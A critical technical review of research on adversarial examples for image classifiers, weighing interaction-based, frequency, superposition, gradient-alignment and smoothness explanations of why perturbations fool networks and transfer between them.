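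In a BagNet, the effects of changes more than one patch width apart add up exactly in the raw scores. On the 16 by 16 grid of the 2021 study, each cell is 14 pixels wide, and two cells can interact only if a single patch touches both. About 15% of pairs meet this condition with 33-pixel patches, and 3% with 9-pixel patches. No pattern can contain more than 16 of the 256 cells. Neighbouring cells can still interact at high context orders, so a BagNet is limited to small patterns but not necessarily to low context orders.

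Brendel and Bethge also checked how close ordinary networks come to this. They masked separate squares covering about a quarter of each image, and compared the change in score from masking them all together with the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more. Ren and colleagues nevertheless found the fall at high context orders in VGG-16 too. This could be due to interactions between neighbouring cells, or to the fact that Ren and colleagues used log-probability while Brendel and Bethge used raw scores.

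Brendel and Bethge did not attack BagNets, and there seems to be no published test with small perturbations of the whole image. The design gives little reason to expect BagNets to resist them. Pixels within a patch still interact, because a deep network nonlinearly combines the 3,267 values in each 33×33-pixel colour patch. An attacker can perturb every patch to lower its evidence a little, and the final score, which averages the evidence across patches, falls by the average reduction. Running PGD with the same perturbation limit on AlexNet and the 17-pixel BagNet, which are about equally accurate, would show whether removing long-range interactions helps.

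The existing tests of BagNet-style models use patch attacks, which can change the pixels in one small region by any amount. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with a patch covering 3% of the image. The network misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs, although the share of wrong predictions from its local features rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%. Their explanation is that each local feature draws on a region 483 pixels wide, larger than the image, so one patch affects most of the features, and that the network averages over features, so a few extreme values can decide the outcome.

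Using small regions, as BagNet does, limits how many features a patch can corrupt, but Xiang and colleagues point out that ordinary averaging remains insecure. Their defense removes abnormally strong evidence for a category before adding up the rest. Whether one region counts then depends on the evidence in other regions, so the defense makes the model more robust by adding interactions between distant regions.

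Clipped BagNet, an earlier defense, also limits the influence of each region, but unlike the later defense, it doesn't need long-range interactions to do so. It limits the evidence that any one patch can contribute, and the scores remain additive across distant regions. This need not reduce accuracy much. When Brendel and Bethge reduced each patch's evidence to 0 or 1, top-five accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points at the best thresholds.

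In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), Metzen and Yatsura trained a network with small receptive fields to provably resist patch attacks. It classified 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and they proved that for 60% of images, no 5 by 5 patch would change the correct answer. Kurdenkova, Cherepnina and colleagues compared clipped and adversarially trained BagNets with a ResNet-18 in *Effect of transformations on the success of adversarial attacks* (2022) and found that the BagNets performed poorly on low-quality images.

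### Predictive features that are not robust

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues attribute attacks to features that help predict the category but flip under a small change. They perturbed images towards a wrong category, labelled them with that category and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained information useful on real data.

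This account is about what features predict, and the order account is about how many units combine to produce an effect, so the two do not contradict each other in general. A non-robust feature can be a large pattern, but it can also be a plain sum, such as the score that separates 3s from 7s. That score has no interactions, and it is right for 98.4% of clean digits and wrong for 99% of perturbed ones.

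Two papers together cast some doubt on the claim that attacks exploit large patterns in particular. Zhou and colleagues found that the effects of large patterns in training data often fail to carry over to test data, whereas the features Ilyas and colleagues describe work on new data by definition. If those features cause most of the vulnerability, large patterns that generalise poorly are an unlikely source of it. But Zhou and colleagues' evidence concerns pattern size, mostly in small networks, and a few large patterns may generalise well.

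### Fine detail and frequency

Other researchers explain attacks in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies are the fine detail in an image, where brightness changes over a few pixels, and low frequencies are its broad areas of light and colour. Ren and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues' *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) among the studies that treat perturbations as high-frequency features, and credit it with finding that adversarial training pushes networks towards low frequencies.

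Frequency is a property of the input, while order describes how the network combines parts of that input. A linear classifier whose weights alternate between positive and negative on neighbouring pixels depends entirely on fine detail, yet none of its pixels interact. A network could need the whole image to recognise a broad colour gradient, which would be a high-order effect of low frequency. Descriptions of an attack by frequency and by order can therefore both be correct. Part of this overlap is not visible in the 2021 grid, because any interaction between pixels in the same 14-pixel cell counts as a single-unit effect.

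Ren and colleagues respond to the frequency account by comparing frequency with interactions. They found that high-order interactions separate clean images from perturbed ones better than frequency does. They applied a Fourier transform to each image and measured the total strength at each frequency. They then calculated Fisher's discriminant ratio, which divides the variance between clean and perturbed images by the variance within each group, for these strengths and for the interactions at each context order. They conclude that interactions better explain "the essential property of adversarial perturbations".

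The comparison puts frequency at a disadvantage by ignoring that the images come in pairs. Photographs differ widely in fine detail, so the variance within each group is large, and a small perturbation barely separates the groups. Comparing each perturbed image with its own original would remove the differences between photographs.

A measure can also separate two groups without explaining an attack. The frequency account predicts that the high-frequency part of a perturbation causes most of the damage. One could test this by splitting the perturbation into high and low frequencies, rescaling both parts to the same length, and adding each separately to the clean photograph. If interactions explain the results better than frequency does, the two parts should cause similar damage whenever they change high-order interactions equally.

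### Features that share directions

In the superposition account, the features are directions in a network's internal activations, and they overlap because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 category scores from 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary entries from 4,096 dimensions.

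If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. On natural inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference is usually small. But an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural data never produce. For instance, if twenty features each have an activation of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, they add 1 to its reading, as much as feature j itself would at full strength.

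This is the linear argument applied to internal features instead of pixels. Each feature adds its own amount to the reading whatever the others do, so interference is not an interaction as defined in the input game. Interactions can arise in the layers that compute the features from the image, or when a later layer applies a nonlinear function to the reading. Superposition is therefore compatible with attacks that appear as high-order changes, but it does not predict them.

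Elhage and colleagues first measured the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). As superposition formed in their small models, vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They were unsure how much this explains in practice, since other theories explain attacks without superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* goes further, calling superposition "at least one causal factor" based on experiments with toy models and a ResNet-18.

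However, an attack does not require superposition. The classifier for 3s and 7s computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, so it has only one direction and no overlapping features to exploit.

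## Penalising interactions among perturbation units to improve transfer

In an attack on a two-class linear classifier, the effect of changing one pixel does not depend on changes to the others. When a perturbation is computed on a deep network, the effects of its parts usually depend more on each other. Wang and colleagues, who presented the transfer claim at ICLR in 2021, found that the parts of a PGD perturbation reinforce each other on average. They argue that these interactions make the perturbation overfit the source model, so they penalise them while computing it. The penalty raised success rates on other models, often by more than 20 percentage points. It is less certain that weaker interactions caused the improvement, partly because the penalty does not simply weaken them.

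### Units added last and units added first

The transfer claim concerns the average over all pairs of I(i,j), the change in unit j's Shapley value when unit i goes from absent to present. As before, v(S) is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong category over the correct one when the attacker adds only the units in S. Computing this average seems to require every subset of the n units, but Wang and colleagues show that nearly all of them cancel. When unit i is always present, the Shapley values of the other units add up to v(N) − v({i}). When it is always absent, they add up to v(N∖{i}) − v(∅). Taking the difference, dividing by the n − 1 partners and averaging over i gives

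mean of I(i,j) = 1/(n − 1) · mean over i of { [v(N) − v(N∖{i})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)] }

The left bracket is what unit i adds when it joins last, and the right bracket is what it adds when it joins first. The average is positive if units do more damage, on average, when they join last than when they join first. With 256 units, computing it requires 514 network outputs.

The drawback is that the average ignores the value of v for sets with more than one unit but fewer than all but one. Suppose a perturbation has ten units, v jumps from 0 to 1 once any k of them are present, and each unit independently still works on the target model with probability 0.7.

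| Units needed (k) | Added last minus added first | Average interaction | Chance of working on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 1 | 1/9 | 3% |
| Any 9 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Any 6 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Any 2 | 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Any 1 | −1 | −1/9 | over 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows fit the transfer claim and suggest a reason for it. A perturbation that needs all its parts fails if any of them does not carry over to the new model, whereas a redundant perturbation can lose some and still work. But the three middle rows have the same average interaction despite very different chances of transferring. With k = 6, for example, each pair has an interaction of 1 when four other units are present and −1 when five are, and the two cancel. In a real network v changes gradually, so the cancellation would not be exact, but the average would still miss most of how v changes at intermediate numbers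 of units.

### Signed and absolute interactions

The penalty used by Wang and colleagues applies to the signed average of the interactions, so it is lower for a perturbation with an average of −1/9 than for one with an average of zero. The parts in the bottom row of the table interact as strongly as those in the top row, but with the opposite sign. The penalty therefore favours redundancy, where the parts together do less than the sum of what each does alone. Wang and colleagues describe their method as decreasing interactions, which suggests that the ideal perturbation has none, but their conclusion associates better transfer with "more negative interactions", and the caption to their pictures of neighbouring cells describes the effect of the penalty in the same terms.

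The penalty doesn't target high orders either, because the average gives every context size the same weight. The only interaction in the top row is at the highest order, with eight other units present, and the only one in the bottom row is at order 0. Moving from the top row to the bottom removes a positive high-order interaction and adds a negative low-order one, and each step lowers the penalty by the same amount. The method's success is therefore no evidence either way on whether attacks exploit high-order interactions in the image.

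One could test whether transfer depends on small interactions or on redundancy by penalising the square of the average interaction instead, which would push the average towards zero from either side. If this improved transfer as much as the signed penalty, small interactions would be enough.

### The correlation between interactions and transfer

To test the claim before building an attack on it, Wang and colleagues made perturbations for ImageNet photographs on two ResNets and two DenseNets. They tried the ResNet perturbations on the DenseNets and the DenseNet perturbations on the ResNets, which gives eight pairs of source and target. The attack minimised

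−ℓ(x + δ) + c · ‖δ‖ₚᵖ

where the last term penalises large perturbations. They varied its weight c, with p set to 2 or 5, and stopped every attack at the same L2 length. For each setting, they computed the average interaction on the source and the transfer utility, which is the rise in v on the target from the clean image to the perturbed one. They report a negative Pearson correlation between the two, so the settings with lower interactions tended to produce perturbations that did more damage to the target.

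Each point in this correlation is one attack setting, averaged over all the test images, so the correlation describes settings, and the relation for individual images could differ. Suppose that with one setting, two images have interactions of 1 and 3 and transfer utilities of 4 and 6. With another, their interactions are 2 and 4 and their utilities are 2 and 4. Within each setting, the image with the larger interaction has the higher transfer utility, but the average interaction and utility are (2, 5) for the first setting and (3, 3) for the second, so the correlation between settings is negative. An attacker choosing the most transferable of several perturbations for one photograph would need to know how interaction relates to transfer among perturbations of the same image, which the study doesn't report.

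Changing c and p alters the interactions, but it also alters how a perturbation spreads over the image and how far it moves the source's output. Interactions are measured in the same units as that output, so an attack that drives the source further into error may have larger interactions only because all its effects are larger. Matching the L2 length doesn't remove this problem, so a better design would also match how far the attacks move the source's output.

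Random noise is a clear exception to the general form of the claim. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues find larger interactions in multi-step perturbations than in Gaussian noise of the same magnitude, yet the noise is far less likely to fool a network. Low interactions can therefore be an advantage only among perturbations that already fool a network.

The reasoning that led to the hypothesis is not secure either. It starts from the finding by Xie and colleagues that multi-step attacks transfer worse than single-step ones. *On Strength and Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports instead that more iterations improve both the attack on the source model and its transfer. If multi-step perturbations have larger interactions and also transfer better, the comparison is evidence against a negative correlation between interactions and transfer. A later paper from Zhang's group,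 *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), says that Xie and colleagues found multi-step attacks to transfer better, but proposes the same negative correlation. This may be a slip, since the hypothesis does not follow from that version of the finding.

### What the penalised attack rewards

The interaction-reduced attack tests the claim more directly because it changes the interactions on purpose. It maximises

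ℓ(x + δ) − λ · (average interaction)

by the same steps as PGD, with interactions measured between the cells of a 16 by 16 grid. λ is 1 for ResNet sources and 2 for the others.

Even 514 outputs would be too many at every step, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. They draw 32 random sets B of 32 cells each and replace the average interaction with

P = mean over B of [v(N) − v(N∖B) − v(B) + v(∅)]

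This penalty measures the interaction between two large units, a random eighth of the perturbation and the rest. It also omits the factor 1/(n − 1). If cells interact only in pairs, P is 32 × 224 = 7,168 times the average interaction, so a λ of 1 is a much heavier penalty than it appears.

Rearranging the terms shows what the attack is looking for:

ℓ − λP = ℓ − λ · v(N) + λ · mean over B of [v(N∖B) + v(B)] − λ · v(∅)

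If ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss, it is almost equal to v(N) once the source is confident in one wrong answer. With λ = 1, the two then cancel, so the complete perturbation drops out of the objective and the attacker maximises how well the small fragment and the large fragment each work on their own. With λ = 2, the complete perturbation has a negative weight. The attacker is therefore searching for redundant perturbations, meaning ones that still work after a random part is removed.

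Computing the penalty this way may also improve transfer for another reason. Each step uses gradients from 64 partly perturbed images as well as the fully perturbed one. Averaging gradients from many slightly different images smooths out details specific to the source model, and other transfer methods rely on this effect. PGD uses one gradient per step, so a fair control would average 64 gradients without the interaction term.

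### Results on other models

The main experiments ran for 100 steps with an L∞ limit of 16/255. The sources were six individual networks and an ensemble of three, and the seven targets were VGG-16, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, SENet-154 and three networks from the Inception family. The penalty raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points in 41 of the 46 combinations of source and target, and lowered it in two. With an L2 limit, it raised the success rate in all 27 combinations tested.

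Wang and colleagues also tested three defended targets, which were Inception networks trained on perturbed images made with other models. They then added the penalty to the skip-gradient method, an existing transfer attack for networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. This attack gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the skip connections. The table lists some of the large gains and every decrease under an L∞ limit.

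| Source and target | Attack | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 to Inception-V4 | PGD | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34 to a defended Inception-V3 | PGD | 9.8% | 29.8% |
| DenseNet-201 to Inception-ResNet-V2 | Skip-gradient | 68.2% | 81.2% |
| Ensemble to ResNet-152 | PGD | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| Ensemble to DenseNet-201 | PGD | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | Skip-gradient | 98.5% | 94.3% |
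| DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152 | Skip-gradient | 93.5% | 91.1% |

The four falls in success are mostly consistent with the idea that the penalty reduces fit to the source. The ensemble consists of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, so its attack on ResNet-152 is not a transfer. In two of the other cases, the target is a larger version of a DenseNet among the sources. When the target closely resembles the source, overfitting to the source does little harm and may even help. The exception is the transfer from DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152, which belong to different families. Success without the penalty was also above 93% in all four cases, which left little room for improvement.

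Raising λ from zero increased the success rate for both sources tested, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. This is better evidence than the correlation between settings because only λ changed. The penalty therefore helps, but perhaps not by making interactions more negative, since a larger λ also gives more weight to the gradients from partial perturbations.

All these success rates come from perturbations chosen using results on the target model. Wang and colleagues found that transfer can peak partway through an attack that adds momentum to the gradient, so they compared attacks at their best step out of 100 to avoid penalising any that ran too long. For each image, they chose the step at which the perturbations of all the other images most often fooled the target. An attacker without access to the target cannot choose the step this way, so the published rates are closer to what each attack could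 achieve with good tuning than to what it would achieve against an unknown model.

### Comparison with attacks that do not penalise interactions

On its own, penalising interactions worked less well than some methods with other aims, which is not what we would expect if interactions are what limits transfer. The penalised attack did worse than the skip-gradient method in 25 of 26 combinations, and worse than the variance-reduced attack, which averages the gradient over copies of the image with added noise, in 24 of 26. On the defended models, a method that makes attacks less sensitive to small shifts of the image did better than the penalised attack in four of six combinations. The penalty was most useful when combined with these methods. With DenseNet-121 as the source, for instance, success on one defended Inception model rose from 27.5% with the shift-insensitive method alone to 51.0%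 with both.

Wang and colleagues argue that the older methods succeed because they also lower interactions, and support this with proofs that depend on the curvature of the loss. They also measure the average interaction for two of the methods.

| Average interaction | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.422 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| Skip-gradient method | −0.012 | 0.037 | 0.395 | 0.308 |
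| Variance-reduced attack | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.137 |

PGD had the largest interactions on every source and transferred worst of the three attacks. Of the other two, the skip-gradient method and the variance-reduced attack, the one with lower interactions had the higher success rate in 18 of 26 combinations. Half of the eight exceptions were on ResNet-152, where the variance-reduced attack did better against four of six targets despite having much larger interactions.

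An attacker can't use the average interaction to choose a source model. PGD perturbations from DenseNet-121 have more than twice the average interaction of those from ResNet-34, yet they transferred better to all seven targets. This does not refute the claim that lower interaction goes with better transfer for a single source, because different networks produce scores on different scales.

The table of averages leaves out the penalised attack, so readers can't tell whether its perturbations have lower or higher interactions than those of the skip-gradient method. If the interactions are lower but the perturbations transfer worse, something other than interactions must account for much of the difference in transfer. If the interactions are higher, the direct penalty is just a weak way of lowering them, and the claim about transfer still stands.

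The strongest attack combined the penalty with momentum, the skip-gradient method and noise averaging. It reached 88.7% from DenseNet-121 to Inception-V4, compared with 79.5% for an attack using only the penalty and the skip-gradient method. Wang and colleagues don't report the full combination without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributes.

### Perturbations made from the interaction term alone

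Wang and colleagues also computed perturbations from the interaction term alone, without the classification loss, using ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as sources. These perturbations still transferred moderately well. The team compared them with random noise that changed every pixel value by the full 16/255.

At first sight, this suggests that low interactions are harmful to networks in their own right. But the interaction term contains v, and v measures how wrong the network's answer is. Minimising P means maximising

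v(N∖B) + v(B) − v(N) − v(∅)

and both fragments score higher when they make the network more wrong. Suppose that the perturbation is so redundant that either fragment does as much damage as the whole. The expression then equals v(N) − v(∅), the attacking utility. In that case, minimising interactions and attacking the network are the same task. The experiment removed the term called the classification loss, but the attacker still knew the correct category and still received a reward for moving the network away from it.

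Wang and colleagues suggest instead that these perturbations may reduce most of the interactions in the network and so damage its "inference patterns". This explanation shifts from the perturbation game to the input game, whose interactions they did not measure, so it remains a guess. Computing the input-game interactions of the same photographs before and after the attack would test it directly.

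### Groups of perturbation pixels

The average over all pairs doesn't show which parts of a perturbation work together. A companion study from the same group, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), looked for groups of strongly interacting pixels, which it calls perturbation components. It used L2-penalised targeted attacks on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. The reward for a set of perturbation pixels was the target category's score minus the correct category's score.

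The study measures the interaction within a set as the Shapley value of the set treated as one player, minus the Shapley values that its members have as separate players. A clustering procedure then starts from blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring groups, four at a time, into larger ones wherever the absolute value of their interaction exceeds a threshold.

Because the procedure uses absolute values, a component can consist of pixels that reinforce each other or of pixels that make each other redundant. The penalised attack discourages reinforcement and encourages redundancy, so finding strong components in a perturbation does not indicate how well it transfers. The threshold is also relative, with 20% of the candidates passing at the first stage and 50% at each later stage, so the procedure finds components even in a perturbation with weak interactions.

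The components did not match recognisable parts of the photographs. In a picture of a girl, one component covered her neck, her hair and other regions with no common meaning. This counts against the idea that perturbation units form shapes such as an edge, which Wang and colleagues use to introduce interactions.

In standard networks, 56% to 69% of components lay mainly on the object rather than the background, compared with 79% to 90% in adversarially trained networks. The share of components that lowered the correct category's score more than they raised the target's also increased in all six comparisons, for example from 44.0% to 68.4% for ResNet-34 on bird photographs. Both results agree with the common observation that adversarially trained networks rely more on the object itself. They do not necessarily reflect a change in how pixels interact, because an attack that concentrates its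 changes on the object will have most of its components there too.

The study also measured how much each region of the photograph helps keep the perturbation small, by repeating the attack without letting it change some regions. L2 and L∞ attacks distributed their perturbations quite differently, but their important regions were similar, with an overlap score of 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 means identical.

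None of these experiments tested the perturbations on a second model. A further experiment could add one component at a time to the photograph, run a target model on the result, and compare components whose pixels reinforce each other with equally damaging components whose pixels are redundant. This would test the transfer claim within individual images, which the correlation between attack settings cannot do.

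## Other predictors of transfer and independent tests

Penalising interactions makes perturbations transfer better, but it also makes them redundant and averages many gradients. Low interaction may therefore cause the better transfer or only accompany its cause. Other researchers have explained transfer by how similarly the source and target models respond to the same change and by how smooth the source model's loss is. These explanations cover results that interactions alone cannot explain, such as the finding that networks with a little adversarial training make better sources than either ordinary or strongly robust ones.

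### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the loss of each model as a straight line near the clean image. Let g_s be the gradient of the source's loss and g_t the gradient of the target's. With an L2 limit of ε, the best attack on the source moves a distance ε along g_s, and the target's loss rises by

ε · (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

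where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε · ‖g_t‖. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is therefore the share of a direct attack's damage that transfers. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so 96% of the damage transfers.

Neural networks are much less aligned than that. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. (Yechao Zhang, who led the study at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is not in Quanshi Zhang's group.) Yet PGD perturbations limited to 8/255 and made on ordinary ResNet-18s fooled the VGG-16 about 71% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide to a multi-step attack, but it suggests that a seventh of the damage is often enough, because ordinary networks are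 easy to fool.

Transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient, ‖g_t‖, because a target with a large gradient is easier to attack from any source. Demontis and colleagues also measure the source's loss variability, which is how much its loss at a given point changes when they retrain it on a different sample of the same data. An attack that exploits a quirk of one training sample is unlikely to work on another model.

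They tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s and on a detector for malicious Android apps. For each learning algorithm, they trained a simple, strongly regularised model and a more complex one. In the digit experiment, they trained the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated everything ten times. For every algorithm, the simple model was the better source, and the difference was statistically significant. Sources trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. Pairs with better-aligned gradients also had more similar perturbations, and more of the damage transferred.

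Demontis and colleagues did not study interactions, but some of their comparisons bear on the transfer claim. Three of the algorithms they tested (linear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers) produce linear scores, so perturbations made on them have zero interactions, whether the model is simple or complex. The simple versions still transferred better, so interactions cannot explain the difference. Local maxima can't explain it either, because any local maximum of a linear score within the size limit is also the best overall. The simple and complex models differ in the direction of their weights. These are small two-category problems, and deep networks may behave differently.

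### Smoothness and flat maxima

Gradient alignment at the clean image describes only the start of an attack. If the two models' gradients change quickly, they may no longer align a short distance away. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A linear score has a constant gradient, so its β is 0.

Yang and colleagues use smoothness and alignment to prove upper and lower bounds on transfer in *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that do not share weaknesses. Their lower bound has the form

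C − k · √(1 − S)

where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs. Making the models smoother raises C and lowers k. Two smooth models whose gradients are at right angles are guaranteed to transfer little. Right angles alone guarantee nothing, because the decision boundaries of two rough models can still lie very close together.

The bounds show the direction of these effects but don't usefully estimate success. When the curvature terms are small, as Yang and colleagues assume, the alignment term alone cancels the attack's entire success rate on the source once S is below 0.5. The average cosine, 0.141, is already far below that, and the smallest must be lower. ReLU networks also have no finite β, because their gradients jump from one linear piece to the next.

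Smoothness is closely related to interaction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, describes how the loss curves. If v is the loss and a second-order approximation holds, the interaction of two parts δ_a and δ_b of a perturbation is δ_aᵀH_abδ_b, where H_ab is the block of H that links them. A smoother source model has less curvature, which limits how large these interactions can be. So when smoothing a source model improves transfer, the result supports the interaction and smoothness accounts equally.

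The two quantities differ, however. If the approximation were exact, two parts would interact equally strongly in every context. But *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* reports that high-order interactions in the perturbation game are much larger than low-order ones, so interactions must also depend on how the curvature changes between the clean image and the perturbed one.

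Transfer may also depend on the shape of the loss around the perturbed image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports Gubri and colleagues' hypothesis that perturbations at flat maxima of the source model's loss transfer better than those at sharp ones. It also cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that some perturbations fail to transfer because they lie in tiny pockets present in the source model but not the target.

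For example, suppose the target's loss has the same shape as the source's but its maximum is shifted by 0.5. If the curvature at the maximum is 8, the transferred perturbation gives a target loss ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1 below the maximum. If the curvature is 0.8, the loss is only 0.1 below the maximum.

The interaction penalty also favours a form of flatness over large steps, because it favours perturbations that still work after the attacker removes a random eighth of them. Its success could therefore be evidence for the flatness account. The paper on twelve methods claims that an attack designed to find flat regions also reduces interactions.

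That paper calls reduced interaction the "essential reason" for better transfer, and sets three requirements for a good explanation: it should cover many existing methods, help to remove components that work against transfer, and lead to new attacks. But a correlate of the real cause could also meet all three. If smoothing a loss both improves transfer and lowers interactions, many successful methods will show low interactions, and penalising interactions will often improve transfer.

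### Slightly robust source models

Changing the source model gives a stronger test. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet with different L2 limits on the training perturbations. They attacked 1,000 photographs, each from a different category, using a random wrong category as the target for each. Such targeted attacks tend to transfer less well than untargeted ones. The attack perturbations had an L∞ limit of 16/255.

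| Target model | Ordinary source | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 (version 2) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP learns to match images with short descriptions, so it differs from the source model in both training task and architecture. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never fooled CLIP in the intended way, but those from the more robust source model did about a quarter of the time.

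The best strength for adversarially training the source model depends on the target. Convolutional targets were easiest to fool from a source trained at a strength of about 0.1, while CLIP and ViT were easier to fool from the source trained at 1. When the target was itself adversarially trained at a strength of 3, the attack success rate kept rising as the source became more robust.

This is a problem for any explanation based only on the source. Wang and colleagues compute the average interaction on the source, so a given set of perturbations has the same average whichever model it is used against. The source trained at 0.1 was better against VGG-16, but the source trained at 1 was better against CLIP. If lower interaction always meant better transfer, the same source would have been better against both. The source's smoothness and loss variability cannot explain the reversal on their own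 either. Some property of the source and target together must matter, and alignment is an obvious candidate.

The best amount of robustness for a source also depends on the attack. The figures in the table come from an attack that raises the raw score of the intended category. With this loss, the source trained at 0.1 did better than the one trained at 1 on eight of ten targets, but with the usual cross-entropy loss it did worse on eight of ten.

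Springer and colleagues attribute the gain to shared features. They perturbed photographs so that the source's last internal layer responded to them as it did to a very different photograph, then checked whether the target's last internal layer did the same. They made 9,900 such images for each source. With VGG-16 as the target, the cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.333 again at 5. With ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206 and fell back to 0.086. Similarity peaked at about the same strengths as attack success.

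They conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network they tested, whereas two ordinary networks may share few. They suggest that strongly robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary target networks rely on. This is consistent with the toy experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, in which adversarially trained models dropped exactly the features built to be non-robust.

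The feature test is not fully independent, because it also measures whether perturbations transfer, in an internal layer rather than in the final answer. If slightly robust sources produced more effective perturbations for some other reason, both measures would rise together. The similarities also can't be compared between targets. CLIP's similarity with the ordinary source was 0.529, although that source's attacks on CLIP succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

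### Why transfer peaks

Zhang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. For each training strength, they measured the source model's alignment with several targets and its smoothness, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is lower for smoother models.

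With small training perturbations, the eigenvalue fell steeply while alignment declined only slightly. With larger ones, alignment kept falling, but the source was already smooth and could not get much smoother. A made-up example shows how this makes transfer peak for slightly robust sources. Suppose the damage to the target is proportional to alignment times the share of the gradient's direction that persists over the length of the attack. An ordinary source with an alignment of 0.14 and a persistent share of 0.4 scores 0.056. A slightly robust one with 0.135 and 0.8 scores 0.108, and a strongly robust one with 0.06 and 0.9 scores 0.054.

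The peak also appeared on commercial image-recognition services. On Alibaba Cloud, untargeted perturbations with an L∞ limit of 16/255 succeeded 52.2% of the time from an ordinary source, 82.6% from a source adversarially trained at a strength of 1, and 60.0% from one trained at 5. On Amazon's service, the rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0%. These results contradict a large earlier study by Mao and colleagues, which found no strong link between adversarial training of the source and transfer in real-world settings.

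Other training methods help to separate smoothness from alignment. Input gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the loss as the image changes, and Jacobian regularisation does the same for the raw scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights whose neighbours also give a low training loss. The table gives the alignment of ResNet-18 sources with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and the success of untargeted attacks at two size limits.

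| Training of the source | Alignment | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 90.6% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 55.6% | 99.7% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 65.8% | 98.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 99.7% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 70.1% | 99.9% |

Input gradient regularisation improved transfer while leaving alignment almost unchanged, so alignment at the clean image is not enough to explain transfer. Smoothness and lower interactions could explain the improvement equally well, since both depend on curvature.

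The results for SAM are harder to reconcile with either of those accounts. Source models trained with SAM were less smooth than those trained with input gradient regularisation, yet they did better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 and in all 12 targeted ones. On ImageNette, SAM did worse in most comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothness does not always decide the outcome. This also limits the earlier finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler source models are better on average.

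Across all the sources, success correlated more strongly with alignment than with smoothness in 22 of the 24 combinations of target and size limit. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for alignment and from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness. Together, the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success. Smoothness mattered more for larger perturbations, as one would expect if smoothness keeps the gradient useful further from the clean image.

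These fits use the same sources that the team used to develop the explanation, so they may overstate how well it would predict transfer from new sources. Many of the sources also differ in several ways at once. Still, the fits are much better evidence for alignment and smoothness than the original correlation was for interaction, because they compare both factors across many kinds of training.

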